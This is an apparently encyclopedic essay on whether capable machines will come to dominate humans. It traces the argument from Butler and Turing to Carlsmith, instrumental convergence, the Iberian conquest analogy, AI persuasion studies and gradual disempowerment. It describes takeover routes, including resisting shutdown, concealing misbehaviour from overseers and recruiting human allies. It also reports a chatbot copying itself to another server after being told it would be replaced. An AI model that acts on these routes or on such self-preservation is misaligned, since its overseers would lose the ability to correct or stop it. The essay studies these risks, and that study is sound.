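# Will machines come to dominate biological species, and can precautions prevent it?

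## The claim and what it means

The idea that machines will come to dominate biological species is older than the computer. It is about capable machines, meaning AI systems, with or without robot bodies, that match or exceed humans at most of the tasks by which people gain and keep power. It holds that such machines will in the long run have power over humans, and so over the other species that humans now control. A stronger version, the inevitability claim, adds that no precaution will prevent this, given enough time. A precaution is any measure that the weaker party takes in advance to avoid domination, such as banning certain research or designing machines to stay obedient.

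### Butler, Turing and Good

On 13 June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter signed "Cellarius". Its writer was Samuel Butler, an Englishman who had recently read *On the Origin of Species*. He contrasted the rapid development of machines with the slow change of plants and animals. He thought that usefulness to people shaped machines as natural selection shaped living things, and that people were daily giving machines more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that would do for them what intellect had done for humans. He concluded that machine dominance was "simply a question of time".

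Butler expected machines to treat people kindly, because they would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their offspring. Man would become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man, and would probably live better than in his wild state. But the need would last only until machines could reproduce by themselves, which Butler found hard to picture but thought possible, since people had an interest in bringing it about.

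Butler nevertheless ends the letter by calling for "war to the death". He wants people to destroy every machine of every sort and return to the primeval condition of the race, and he takes any objection that this is impossible as proof that servitude has already begun. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this. War would be pointless if machine supremacy is certain, and there is less reason to fight masters who will be kind. The letter is most coherent as a conditional forecast that machines will be supreme unless people stop now, which may no longer be possible.

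Butler kept changing his mind. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018), a history of early writing on evolving machines, describes a second letter, of 1865, in which he treated machines as extensions of the human body that improve it. By the time of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he feared that they lived on their makers like parasites. The people of Erewhon have done roughly what the first letter demanded. In Maria Popova's retelling, in an essay also called *Darwin Among the Machines*, they concluded that machines would supplant the human race, and banned them. The treatise at the centre of the novel concedes that existing machines are harmless and bases its argument on how fast they change. It also admits that populations had grown because of machinery, so withdrawing it suddenly would bring anarchy and want, and that people had to choose between much suffering now and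 being gradually superseded later.

Most of the early writers Taylor and Dorin review thought that machines would inevitably evolve to be ever more intelligent. Only Karel Čapek, whose play *R.U.R.* (1920) brought the word "robot" into English, wrote at length about human control over machine reproduction. In the play, the humans keep the formula for the robots' living material in a safe, and it is all they have to bargain with when the robots revolt.

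Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid the foundations of computing, made the forecast in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for the BBC radio discussion programme *The '51 Society*. He argued that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. He concluded that we should therefore expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. Turing gave reasons why machines would surpass humans in ability, but he assumed without argument that they would then take control.

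I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken codes with Turing during the war, is the best-known example of someone who changed his mind. His 1965 paper defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good welcomed this, and opened his paper by declaring that man's survival depended on building the machine early. But James Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the paper usually leave out its proviso that the machine must be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

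In 1998 Good wrote a short account of his own life to accompany an award, and Barrat later got a copy from Good's assistant. In it, Good now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and thought that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over". He saw rivalry between states as the obstacle to precaution, whereas Butler had seen it in people's dependence on machines. Good wrote only a few sentences on the matter and didn't work out an argument, so his reversal is better evidence of what a well-placed observer came to fear than of what will happen.

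### What counts as domination

A definition of domination has to cover both Butler's future, in which humans are contented domestic animals, and Good's, in which they are extinct. Domination is a lasting state in which one party can decide the fate of another, and the other cannot effectively refuse or reverse those decisions. It takes three forms, all of which already exist between humans and other animals. Under rule, the stronger party gives orders and the weaker has to obey, as a plough horse does. In displacement, the weaker party shrinks or dies out because the stronger takes its resources or living space, with or without ill will, as when forest birds lose their trees to farmland. In benevolent guardianship, the stronger party looks after the weaker but makes the final decisions, as owners do for pet dogs.

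Some people now recommend guardianship by machines, which many would hesitate to call domination. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that AI workers in San Francisco consider "handover" one of the better outcomes. Humanity would cede control of its future to a godlike AI and live on in comfort. Teslo asks what democracy could mean under that arrangement, and when most of humanity would have consented to it. A defender might answer that a good guardian would leave people free, but their fate would still depend on its goodwill if it could withdraw that freedom and nobody could stop it.

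The definition does not require machines to be conscious or to hate anyone, and superior ability alone does not meet it. In John W. Campbell's story *The Machine* (1935), which Taylor and Dorin summarise, a machine far abler than its makers provides for all their needs. When it finds them degenerating and worshipping it, it leaves the planet so that they can learn to live by themselves. It gives up its power over them, although they have no say in that decision either.

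### Possible, likely, inevitable

Machine domination is possible if it happens in at least one future consistent with what people know about the world. It is likely if the futures in which it happens are together more probable than the rest. It is inevitable only if it happens in every future consistent with what people know, including those in which humans take the best available precautions.

Predictions of machine rule often treat a possible takeover as likely, or a likely one as certain. A coherent story of a takeover shows that one is possible. A trend in computing power may show that machines will overtake humans, but this makes domination likely only if overtaking tends to bring power, as the roboticist Kevin Warwick argued in the 1990s that it does. Even then, domination isn't certain, because humans would have to make a fairly long series of mistaken choices and stick to them before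 machines held tyrannical power.

One lasting way to avoid machine dominance is enough to refute the claim that it is inevitable, but refuting the claim that it is possible requires ruling out every route to it. A conditional claim, such as "inevitable once such machines exist", is compatible with dominance being avoidable, provided that people can decline to build the machines. It becomes a claim of full inevitability only with the added premise that nobody can stop people from building them.

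### What "in the long run" adds

Most versions of the claim rely on long spans of time, since a small danger that recurs for long enough seems certain to end in disaster. Whether disaster is certain depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance each year that a disaster will happen if it has not happened already. If the hazard is *h* every year, the chance of escaping for *n* years is (1 − *h*)^*n*. A hazard of 1 per cent gives 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, after a century, and 0.99^500, under 1 per cent, after five centuries. Making the hazard ten times smaller only delays the disaster, because the chance of escape then falls to 37 per cent after a thousand years instead of a hundred. If the hazard stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of escaping for ever is zero.

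If the yearly hazard starts at 1 per cent and halves every century, the hazards add up to 1 over the first century (a hundred years at 0.01), 1/2 over the second, 1/4 over the third, and so on. The total approaches 2, and nearly all of it comes from the first few centuries. For small hazards, the chance of escape is close to *e* (about 2.718) raised to minus the total, so the chance of escaping for ever is about *e*^−2, or 13 per cent.

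For the chance of escape to stay above zero, the hazard must fall fast enough. Suppose the yearly hazard is 1 per cent in the first century, 1/2 per cent in the second, 1/3 per cent in the third, and so on. The total over the centuries, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, grows without limit, so the chance of escape falls slowly towards zero.

| Yearly hazard | Escape after 100 years | After 500 years | After 1,000 years | For ever |
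|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, constant | 37% | 0.7% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 0.1%, constant | 90% | 61% | 37% | 0 |
| 1%, divided by the number of the century | 37% | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| 1%, halving every century | 37% | 14% | 13% | 13% |

In general, if no single year makes disaster certain, the chance of escaping disaster for ever is above zero exactly when the hazards of all future years add up to a finite total. Disaster is therefore inevitable only if the hazard does not fall fast enough to keep that total finite. The 1 per cent is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real figure. Uncertainty about the hazard also matters, because an even chance that some safeguard will bring it to zero for good would keep the long-run chance of escape at or above 50 per cent, however high the hazard would otherwise be.

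Some of the best-known disagreements about AI are fundamentally about this curve. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract chains of reasoning from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. They paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions about existential risk and found that 82 per cent of 9,182 pairs contradicted each other, mainly over forecasts and what causes what. One podcast's guests don't represent expert opinion, but the chains are useful. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argues that it would require the most complex software ever written to run without bugs for a hundred years or more, with no second chance after a failure. Yann LeCun, another AI researcher, argues in effect that the hazard falls, because countermeasures have followed every technological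 breakthrough and advances spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

Yampolskiy concludes that nobody can guarantee permanent safety, which is a weaker claim than inevitability. In the last row of the table, there is no guarantee either, but the chance of escape is still 13 per cent.

### Where opinion stood in 2026

Some people believe that machines will replace humans and that humans should be glad of it. The roboticist Hans Moravec was hopeful about this in the 1980s. By 1999, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species?*, enthusiasts dismissed the common revulsion at the idea as "species chauvinism" and said that nobody could prevent superintelligent machines anyway.

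Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award in 2025, gives the clearest current version of the argument. In Dwarkesh Patel's September 2025 interview *Richard Sutton*, he laid out four steps: no government or organisation gives humanity a unified point of view; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power. He concludes that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, though he allows that it could go well or badly. The first step, which is close to Good's point about international competition, counts against precautions that need worldwide agreement but not against others. The conclusion depends mainly on the fourth step, which Sutton presents as clear and certain. His conclusion is also broader than machine domination, since the successors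 could be augmented humans.

Sutton asks people to think of AIs as offspring. In Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he said that human understanding and consciousness "can go on without meat humans". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, answered in the same article that this was "playing dice with humanity's future" and ought to be a crime.

TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes the entrepreneur Dan Faggella as hoping for a "worthy successor" that would exceed all of humanity in capability and, as a consequence, in moral value. David Shapiro's *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* (2026) sums up Faggella's position as a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. A duty presupposes a choice, so this is a case for welcoming succession and does little to show that it must happen. *Reframing AI Loss of Control*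 (2026) counts Faggella among the more nuanced "AI successionists", the press's current name for people with this outlook, because he opposes human torment and destruction. Sigal Samuel's 2026 Vox report from one of their gatherings, *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, lists people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI among the attendees.

Critics object to welcoming replacement on several grounds. Times Higher Education's *The end is nigh* raised the old philosophical worry that computers, however clever, might not be conscious, in which case their lives would have no worth to weigh against the human lives lost. This is a serious objection to justifying replacement by the successors' moral value, but it has no bearing on whether replacement will happen. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* argues that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about together,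 and that ideas recasting replacement as good spread because they relieve the strain. That may explain why the belief is popular, but it doesn't show that the belief is false. Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains that the term "AI successionism" is too narrow, since many technologists who reject replacement by separately built machines still want transformed, digital versions of humans to supersede the biological species. Torres doubts that biological humans would survive long under that outcome either.

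A second group believes domination is inevitable once machines are capable enough, and dreads it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes an "extinction doctrine", according to which developers are not on track to learn how to control superintelligence before they build it, and could not regain control of systems that pursued incompatible goals. One employee of a large AI laboratory told Teslo that after superintelligence, "which we cannot stop at this point", he saw no option for humanity except rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. The group's forecast depends on superintelligence being built, which he takes as certain.

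Others deny that clause. The essay *Keep the Future Human* calls the inevitability of superintelligence "a choice masquerading as fate" and proposes hard global limits that would keep AI's general capability near the human level. LeCun also thinks the danger can be avoided, but through gradual development and countermeasures. In *The human era is ending*, the philosopher John Gray (2023) agrees with Sutton that there is no agent able to steer AI on humanity's behalf, and he sees no prospect of removing the threat. Yet he does not expect a single machine successor. He thinks machines may still fail to dominate, because rival AI systems may wreck one another and leave human survivors.

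Finally, some think the fear is misconceived. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) argues that people are frightened by the idea of a machine that wants something, and questions whether machines can want anything. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, believes they can. In a 2025 lecture he described an experiment in which researchers told a chatbot that they would replace it, and then found that it had copied itself to another server. Whether machines can want things matters less to whether they could displace a species than to whether they could rule it, because a species can lose its habitat to something that wants nothing, such as a rising sea.

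## How greater ability could turn into power

Sutton's claim that the most intelligent things around will gain power was already familiar in the 1990s. Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, made the argument in a book, *March of the Machines*, and more briefly in a newspaper article, *Come in humans, your time is up* (1997). He wrote that many animals are stronger or faster than humans, so human dominance must come from intelligence. He predicted that machines will one day be more intelligent than humans and will therefore dominate them, and he said humans should be ready for "a life of slavery".

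The argument relies on a general rule that the more intelligent party ends up in control, and human dominance over other animals is only one instance of it.

### Warwick's version

One of Warwick's own examples counts against the rule. If a superhuman with a thousand times the normal brain power were born, he wrote, people could probably drop it in the Thames one night and sleep soundly afterwards. He meant that the threat would come from machines, not biology. But the superhuman would lose because it would start life under the control of people who could kill it, and machines also start out under human control.

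In his account, machines would get out of that position largely through military rivalry and human dependence, either of which could put them in charge without a large lead in intelligence. He thought that a network with no physical means of acting could take over banking and trade but little else. The danger would come when people gave such networks weapons. An automatic defence system might decide to fire first, especially if the enemy had an intelligent system too, and the side with the more intelligent system would win. Switching the system off would leave its owners exposed. He also thought that nobody could switch off the internet, because it was too big and people depended on it too much.

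Alex Andrew raised a further problem in *In the Mind of the Machine* (1999), his review of a revised edition of the book. He observed that Warwick mostly equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which makes the argument close to a tautology. Under that definition the most intelligent party always dominates, but faster chips and better chess programs are no evidence that machines will be the most intelligent. They are relevant evidence if intelligence means skill at reasoning, but then it is no longer true by definition that the most intelligent party dominates.

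### The gorilla comparison

In 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the comparison with animals its usual name, the "gorilla problem". The fate of gorillas now depends more on human decisions than on their own actions, and people who build machines more intelligent than themselves may end up in a similar position. In the AI Podcast interview *The Control Problem of Super-Intelligent AI*, Russell said it doesn't take a genius to see that making something smarter than yourself might be a problem, and he traced the worry to Turing's 1951 radio talk. Russell's view is more cautious than that of Warwick, who was certain.

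Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, calls the same comparison with chimpanzees suggestive but "far from airtight" in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. Human control over other species has limits, and it may come as much from accumulated culture and technology as from individual brains. A lone, uneducated human would probably do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Greater intelligence therefore seems to bring control only if the lead is large enough, or of the right kind, to produce things like farming and guns.

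Carlsmith thinks a more important difference is that chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas humans can control many aspects of how they build machines. The comparison is therefore relevant to precautions only if that control fails. It could fail because developers often search for a system that performs well rather than choosing its objectives directly. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans came to care about many other things.

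### Do the cleverest rule?

In *The supposed inevitability of robot domination* (2000), Blay Whitby and a co-author replied to Warwick that the most intelligent people do not rule human societies and never have, and that the most knowledgeable do not either. They argued that other factors matter at least as much in gaining power, and thought it was understandable hubris for academics to believe otherwise.

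Whitby and his co-author did accept that a takeover could happen. Their companion piece, *The possibility of robot domination*, discusses the social scientist Perri 6 (his surname is the numeral), who had called the idea incoherent. He argued that machines would need judgement, the ability to act together, and a vast amount of real-world knowledge that would take great resources to acquire. To gain judgement and act together, they would have to become full members of human society, and their rise would then look like ordinary human politics. The paper replies that needing great resources does not make a takeover impossible. Humans have since supplied much of the knowledge by training language models on text from nearly every field. Joining human society would not rule out domination either, because a party that rose by legitimate means could still become impossible to remove.

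The reply about clever people answers Warwick's argument, but it depends on differences among humans being a good guide to differences between humans and machines. Human brains are all roughly the same size and speed, and a brilliant person still has only one body and one working day. Carlsmith points out that neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while computer chips run at about two billion cycles a second, and that people can copy software far more easily than brains. Even if professors do badly in elections now, a professor who could run ten thousand copies of herself would have a different kind of political power.

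Carlsmith also avoids the argument about what intelligence is. He considers systems that outperform the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research, military and political strategy, hacking and persuasion. The systems must also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over humans. This removes Andrew's tautology, but evidence that machines are good at mathematics is no longer enough, because each of these abilities needs separate evidence.

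### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith breaks the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, assuming the earlier claims are true.

| Claim | Probability (2021) |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
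| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of these probabilities is about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. The last row is about whether the outcome would be bad, which domination does not require, and leaving it out still gives about 5 per cent. If developers can build such systems and will want to, these figures put the probability of a permanent loss of power at 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40, or about 10 per cent.

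Carlsmith calls the numbers unstable, and when he tried low and high values for each claim, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent. They are one person's judgements and only run to 2070, so they don't settle what happens in the long run. But they do show that someone can believe in the danger and still think it far from inevitable. They also show that he is least sure whether it is hard to build systems that don't seek power, and whether humans would fail to stop the ones that do.

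### Why a machine with almost any goal might want power

Whitby and his co-author also complained that writers on robot takeover assume robots would have a motive. Gaining power over humans would take a great deal of effort, and the two saw no reason why robots would make that effort unless malevolent people had programmed them to.

The usual explanation is instrumental convergence, the idea that some things are useful for nearly every goal, which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed between 2008 and 2012. A machine that plans ahead and has an accurate picture of the world will predict that money, computing power and influence raise its chances of success, and that being switched off lowers them. Its best plan will then include gaining resources and staying on, unless its goals or training count against this. This is true even if the machine has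 no fear of death or love of power. It may also resist changes to its goals, since a machine with different goals would stop working towards the present ones.

Carlsmith gives the example of a system that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one during certain storms. This flaw could do serious harm without threatening anyone's control over the system. The system would become much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or blocked engineers who tried to remove it.

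A simple experiment produced behaviour of this kind. OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded hiders only for staying out of sight and seekers only for seeing them, yet the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. When the seekers began using ramps to get over the blocks, the hiders learned to take the ramps first and lock them away. Carlsmith cautions that the world was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning the players did.

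Carlsmith answers the objection that most people don't chase power by arguing that whether they do depends on how easily they can get it. Few people try to found a billion-dollar company, because the effort is unlikely to be worthwhile, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that defenders of instrumental convergence fail to separate three claims of very different strength. The weakest is that power would help an agent reach its goals. A stronger claim is that the agent will pursue power, and a much stronger one is that it will do so to the point where humanity permanently loses control. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Defenders have to show that machines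 will lack comparable scruples, or hold them too weakly to matter.

Some researchers have tried to settle the matter with mathematics. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues modelled an agent that moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward in each. They defined its power in a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s* itself, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. E is the average over the different reward functions the agent might have. The agent therefore has more power in states where it can do well under more of these reward functions. Turner and colleagues proved that if one state offers all the options of another plus more, the first gives at least as much power for most ways of shuffling the rewards among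 states. An agent that is switched off has only one option, staying off. As a simplified example, suppose a machine could end up in any of ten lasting conditions, one of which is being off. If each is equally likely to be the most rewarding, the machine will get more reward by staying on nine times out of ten.

Thorstad accepts the proof but denies that it gives us reason to expect a takeover. He imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the model, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting argument implies that most agents will go there and stay, so designers could make machines safe by telling them about Dreamland. This seems absurd because a sensible machine would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, but in that case the number of states is also little evidence of how a machine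 would respond to being switched off. He adds that a machine acts on its actual goals, not on shuffled versions of them. Developers don't pick goals at random, so the theorem is better evidence of what training has to overcome than of what trained machines will do.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea that power is useful for most goals. He drops the assumption that agents add up rewards over time, and considers an agent with randomly generated preferences over final outcomes. Power is useful for most such preferences, but we often can't tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. For instance, whether money or skilled allies bring more power depends on what the agent wants to do with them. The prediction that agents will seek power is firmer for those with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute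 power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome can satisfy almost any goal. If he is right, good behaviour by weak machines is poor evidence of how strong ones will behave.

Thorstad is more hopeful about machines built on language models, because they understand morality and instructions far better than the simple game-playing systems in the standard examples of machines pursuing the wrong goals. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. This is decent evidence that the model understood what people want. But Carlsmith argued in 2021 that understanding is not the main difficulty, since a capable machine would understand human wishes whether or not it shared them. A machine trying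 to get deployed would have good reason to give the same answer.

In a later essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, Carlsmith assumes that a rational machine will attempt a takeover only if it sees a realistic chance of success. The obstacles it faces therefore affect whether it tries, as well as whether it succeeds.

### Breakaway machines against loyal ones

Warwick compared the human brain, which has little room to grow, with machine networks that can expand indefinitely. Andrew objected that a breakaway group of machines would face human brains working together with "loyal or enslaved machines", which he thought made a takeover rather less likely. Carlsmith likewise expects that by the time such machines exist, people will have much better ways to detect and resist them, including some that use AI.

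This is a good reply to anyone who pictures a superintelligence released into today's world, but it depends on the loyal machines staying loyal when it matters. Suppose ten machines stand guard and each has a 10 per cent chance of defecting. If they defect independently, the chance that most of them defect is about 1 in 7,000. If they share a design and a single hidden flaw would make them all defect, the chance is 10 per cent, and adding more guards of the same design does not reduce it. The comparison is therefore much more reassuring if the guards come from different developers and are trained by different methods, or if people can check their loyalty directly.

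The loyal machines must also be able to match the disloyal ones. Carlsmith notes that making a system safe may be expensive or make it less capable, which would put careful developers behind careless ones. Attackers may have an advantage in some fields, and a hidden group has time to prepare. But a breakaway group has to find computing power and money, and perhaps factories and human helpers, without being noticed. Early failures by weaker machines would probably alert people and lead to recalls, new laws or even bans. Carlsmith warns that these failures may become rarer as machines learn which misbehaviour people will catch, so a quiet period could mean either that the machines are safe or that they have become more careful not to get caught.

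There might also be no highly capable AI systems loyal to humans. If nearly all the most capable systems sought power in unintended ways, conflicts among them would not necessarily help humans. Carlsmith points out that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single person rules the world.

### Three Iberian conquests

The side with far more people and resources has sometimes lost. Writing for the research group AI Impacts in 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo used three such cases from history to argue that a takeover would not require an overwhelming advantage. He said he was not a historian and had not studied the cases in detail. His figures are roughly these.

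| Leader | European force | Opponent | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | About 500 men on landing; about 1,000 at the final assault, with 80,000 to 200,000 local allies | The Aztec empire, several million people | 1519 to 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 soldiers on arrival | The Inca empire, much larger than the Aztec | 1532 to 1572 for complete control |
| Afonso de Albuquerque | Usually about 1,000 | Strategic ports around the Indian Ocean | 1506 to 1513 |

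Cortés took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace and for a time ruled through him. Pizarro did much the same to the Inca emperor in Peru, after ambushing him at their first meeting. The Spaniards had steel, horses and guns, but too few to explain victory at such odds, and Afonso's enemies sometimes had more cannon than he did. Kokotajlo attributes the victories to a moderate lead in technology and to better strategy and diplomacy, which he thinks came from experience. The Portuguese had spent a century taking ports around Africa, and Pizarro could copy Cortés. The conquerors also knew little about the places they invaded, and they fought among themselves. Cortés had to defeat a larger Spanish force that came to arrest him. A machine might therefore need only a similar lead over its rivals to take power.

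The most common objection is that disease explains the Spanish victories. Europeans brought smallpox to peoples with no immunity, and by the time Pizarro arrived the Incas had suffered a devastating epidemic and were fighting a civil war. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox reached the Aztec capital only after Cortés had killed the emperor and fled the city, and that it struck his local allies as well. He thought it helped the Spaniards mainly by spreading chaos. By his estimate, the Aztecs had 160 to 600 warriors for every man who landed with Cortés, so even after losing nine in ten they would have heavily outnumbered the Spaniards. But an epidemic that severe also kills commanders and leaves fields untended, so it weakens a society beyond the loss of warriors. Kokotajlo conceded that if disease was important, the lesson is that a moderate advantage can be enough when combined with general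 disruption.

He also replied that disease played no part in Afonso's success. That is true, but Afonso also came less close to domination than the conquerors whom disease helped. He wanted ports and did not try to conquer the empires behind them. The political scientist J. C. Sharman has argued that Europeans in Asia in this period had no general military superiority, and got by largely because they kept to the sea and deferred to the great land powers. Outside the captured ports, Asian rulers could still refuse Portuguese demands.

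Local allies are a more serious difficulty. Spaniards made up about 1 per cent of the attacking force in the final assault on the Aztec capital. Historians such as Matthew Restall have stressed how much of the fighting indigenous allies did. On this view, the war was largely between Mexican peoples, and the Spaniards ended up in control. Kokotajlo treats this as part of his case, because the Spaniards won by recruiting people who hated Aztec rule and later broke their treaties with them. He suggests that a machine takeover might look more like a war between human factions than a war between humans and robots, with one faction's AI advisers as the real rulers by the end.

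That seems right as far as it goes, and it means that superior numbers give divided people little protection. The conquests support the view that a modestly superior party could take over, but they are weaker evidence of how likely that is. Kokotajlo says he didn't pick the three cases selectively, since they all come from one small region and period, but he didn't count the expeditions that failed. One reader of his post pointed out that in Africa and Brazil, where there was no central government to seize, local peoples sometimes played the Europeans against each other.

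### Persuasion and long tasks in 2026

If conquest can depend on winning allies, it matters how persuasive machines are. The best evidence comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the main experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and rated it again. The AI shifted opinion by about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people and 6.9 for professional canvassers. Elite debaters, four of them world champions, managed 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics and could win £1,000.

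The researchers then let the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. This raised their score to 9.7, still 4 points behind the AI. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI write short messages at human speed. Normally its replies averaged 294 words and came in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. The AI's advantage seems to lie mostly in how much information it can supply. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, while canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

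These results meet part of Carlsmith's definition, since persuasion is one of the tasks that bring power, and machines now do it better than the best humans, at least in writing. But five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were also volunteers in paid surveys who had agreed to a conversation, and changing an opinion on a policy is a much smaller step than joining a revolt.

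To use persuasion as Cortés did, a machine would also have to carry out a long plan. Tarsney describes agents in which a person supplies a goal, a language model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries out the plan and adjusts it as results come in. By late 2026 such agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Cortés's campaign lasted two years, against people who were trying to kill him. Programming tasks have no such opponents, so success at them is only indirect evidence of how a machine would do in a contest like his.

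In the persuasion experiments, people decided what the AI would argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues expect that such systems could add to the influence of whoever can afford the best ones, or of the companies that build them and choose which positions they defend. For now, then, AI's greater skill at persuasion mainly strengthens some people against others. Kokotajlo's scenario begins this way, and its AI advisers come to rule only if the people they help can no longer overrule them.

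## How humans could hand over control by degrees

People could gradually lose the power to overrule their AI advisers. They might follow the advice because it is good, stop practising the decisions that machines make for them, and find years later that they cannot manage alone. This could happen even if no machine wanted power or could win a war, so the usual reasons for expecting humans to defeat a machine revolt do not apply.

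### Drifting into dependence

The best-known statement of the idea is a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, described in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000) being troubled by the passage, which he read in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The book doesn't name Kaczynski as the author until the next page. Joy, whose friend had been gravely injured by one of the bombs, called Kaczynski's actions criminally insane but saw some merit in the reasoning.

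Kaczynski thought people would let machines make more and more decisions because the results were better. Meanwhile, society would become so complex that humans could no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently. People would then have "no practical choice but to accept all of the machines' decisions", because turning the machines off "would amount to suicide". He did not claim that people would choose to give up power or that machines would seize it.

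Machines' better decisions lead to this kind of dependence, as Kaczynski concluded, only if the lost skill is slow to recover or the system has become too large or complex for people to run by hand. People have relied on calculators for decades but could still do without them, since anyone who had to could relearn long division in a week or so.

Joy took his worries to Danny Hillis, a supercomputer designer, and asked about Kurzweil's prediction that humans would merge with robots. Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them, and he seemed at peace with this. If Kaczynski was right, though, people would lose control by getting used to each change.

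Charles Simon's *Will computers revolt?* (2019) tells four stories about how machines might overtake humans. In one, the "peaceful-coexistence" scenario, people hand over control gradually. Computers first offer judgements, where spreadsheets offered only figures. They make mistakes, but people give their advice more weight as their record improves. Nobody gives them absolute control of weapons, but generals consult them before every significant decision. The people best placed to switch the machines off are also those who gain most from them. A president, Simon writes, is unlikely to unplug the computer that helped him get elected. Eventually the machines run the factories, design their own successors and manage famine and disease. Simon writes that the human population "will not even notice" if the machines are patient.

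Simon's other scenarios involve conflict. A despot or a company might use early machines to take over the world, but he thinks this danger would end within a few generations of machines, once they were advanced enough to refuse. A rogue machine might turn destructive, but other machines would hunt it down because it threatened them too. People might also revolt, but the machines' owners would defend the machines, much as the British authorities defended factory owners against the Luddites, the weavers who wrecked mechanical looms in the 1810s. Simon thinks that all four paths lead to machine dominance and that people can only choose among them.

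He also doubts that anyone could shut the machines down. Their software would be spread over many servers in remote places, on infrastructure designed to keep running through any calamity, and owners would keep backups in vaults. He hopes programmers will make an off switch a priority.

At the end of the story, humans live comfortably, in smaller numbers, rather like pets, and the machines remove the few who are destructive. This guardianship is benevolent, but little ensures that it will stay that way. The machines have no practical use for people, and Simon expects them to keep humans around partly for the weak reason that human art would give them an unfamiliar point of view.

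### Why institutions have served people

Simon assumes that governments and companies will go on looking after people while machines take over the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), who give the fullest modern version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, dispute this. They accept that large institutions serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy. But they think a less visible cause matters more: institutions have always needed human labour and thought to function. Nobody knows how they would behave without that need, because it has never been absent.

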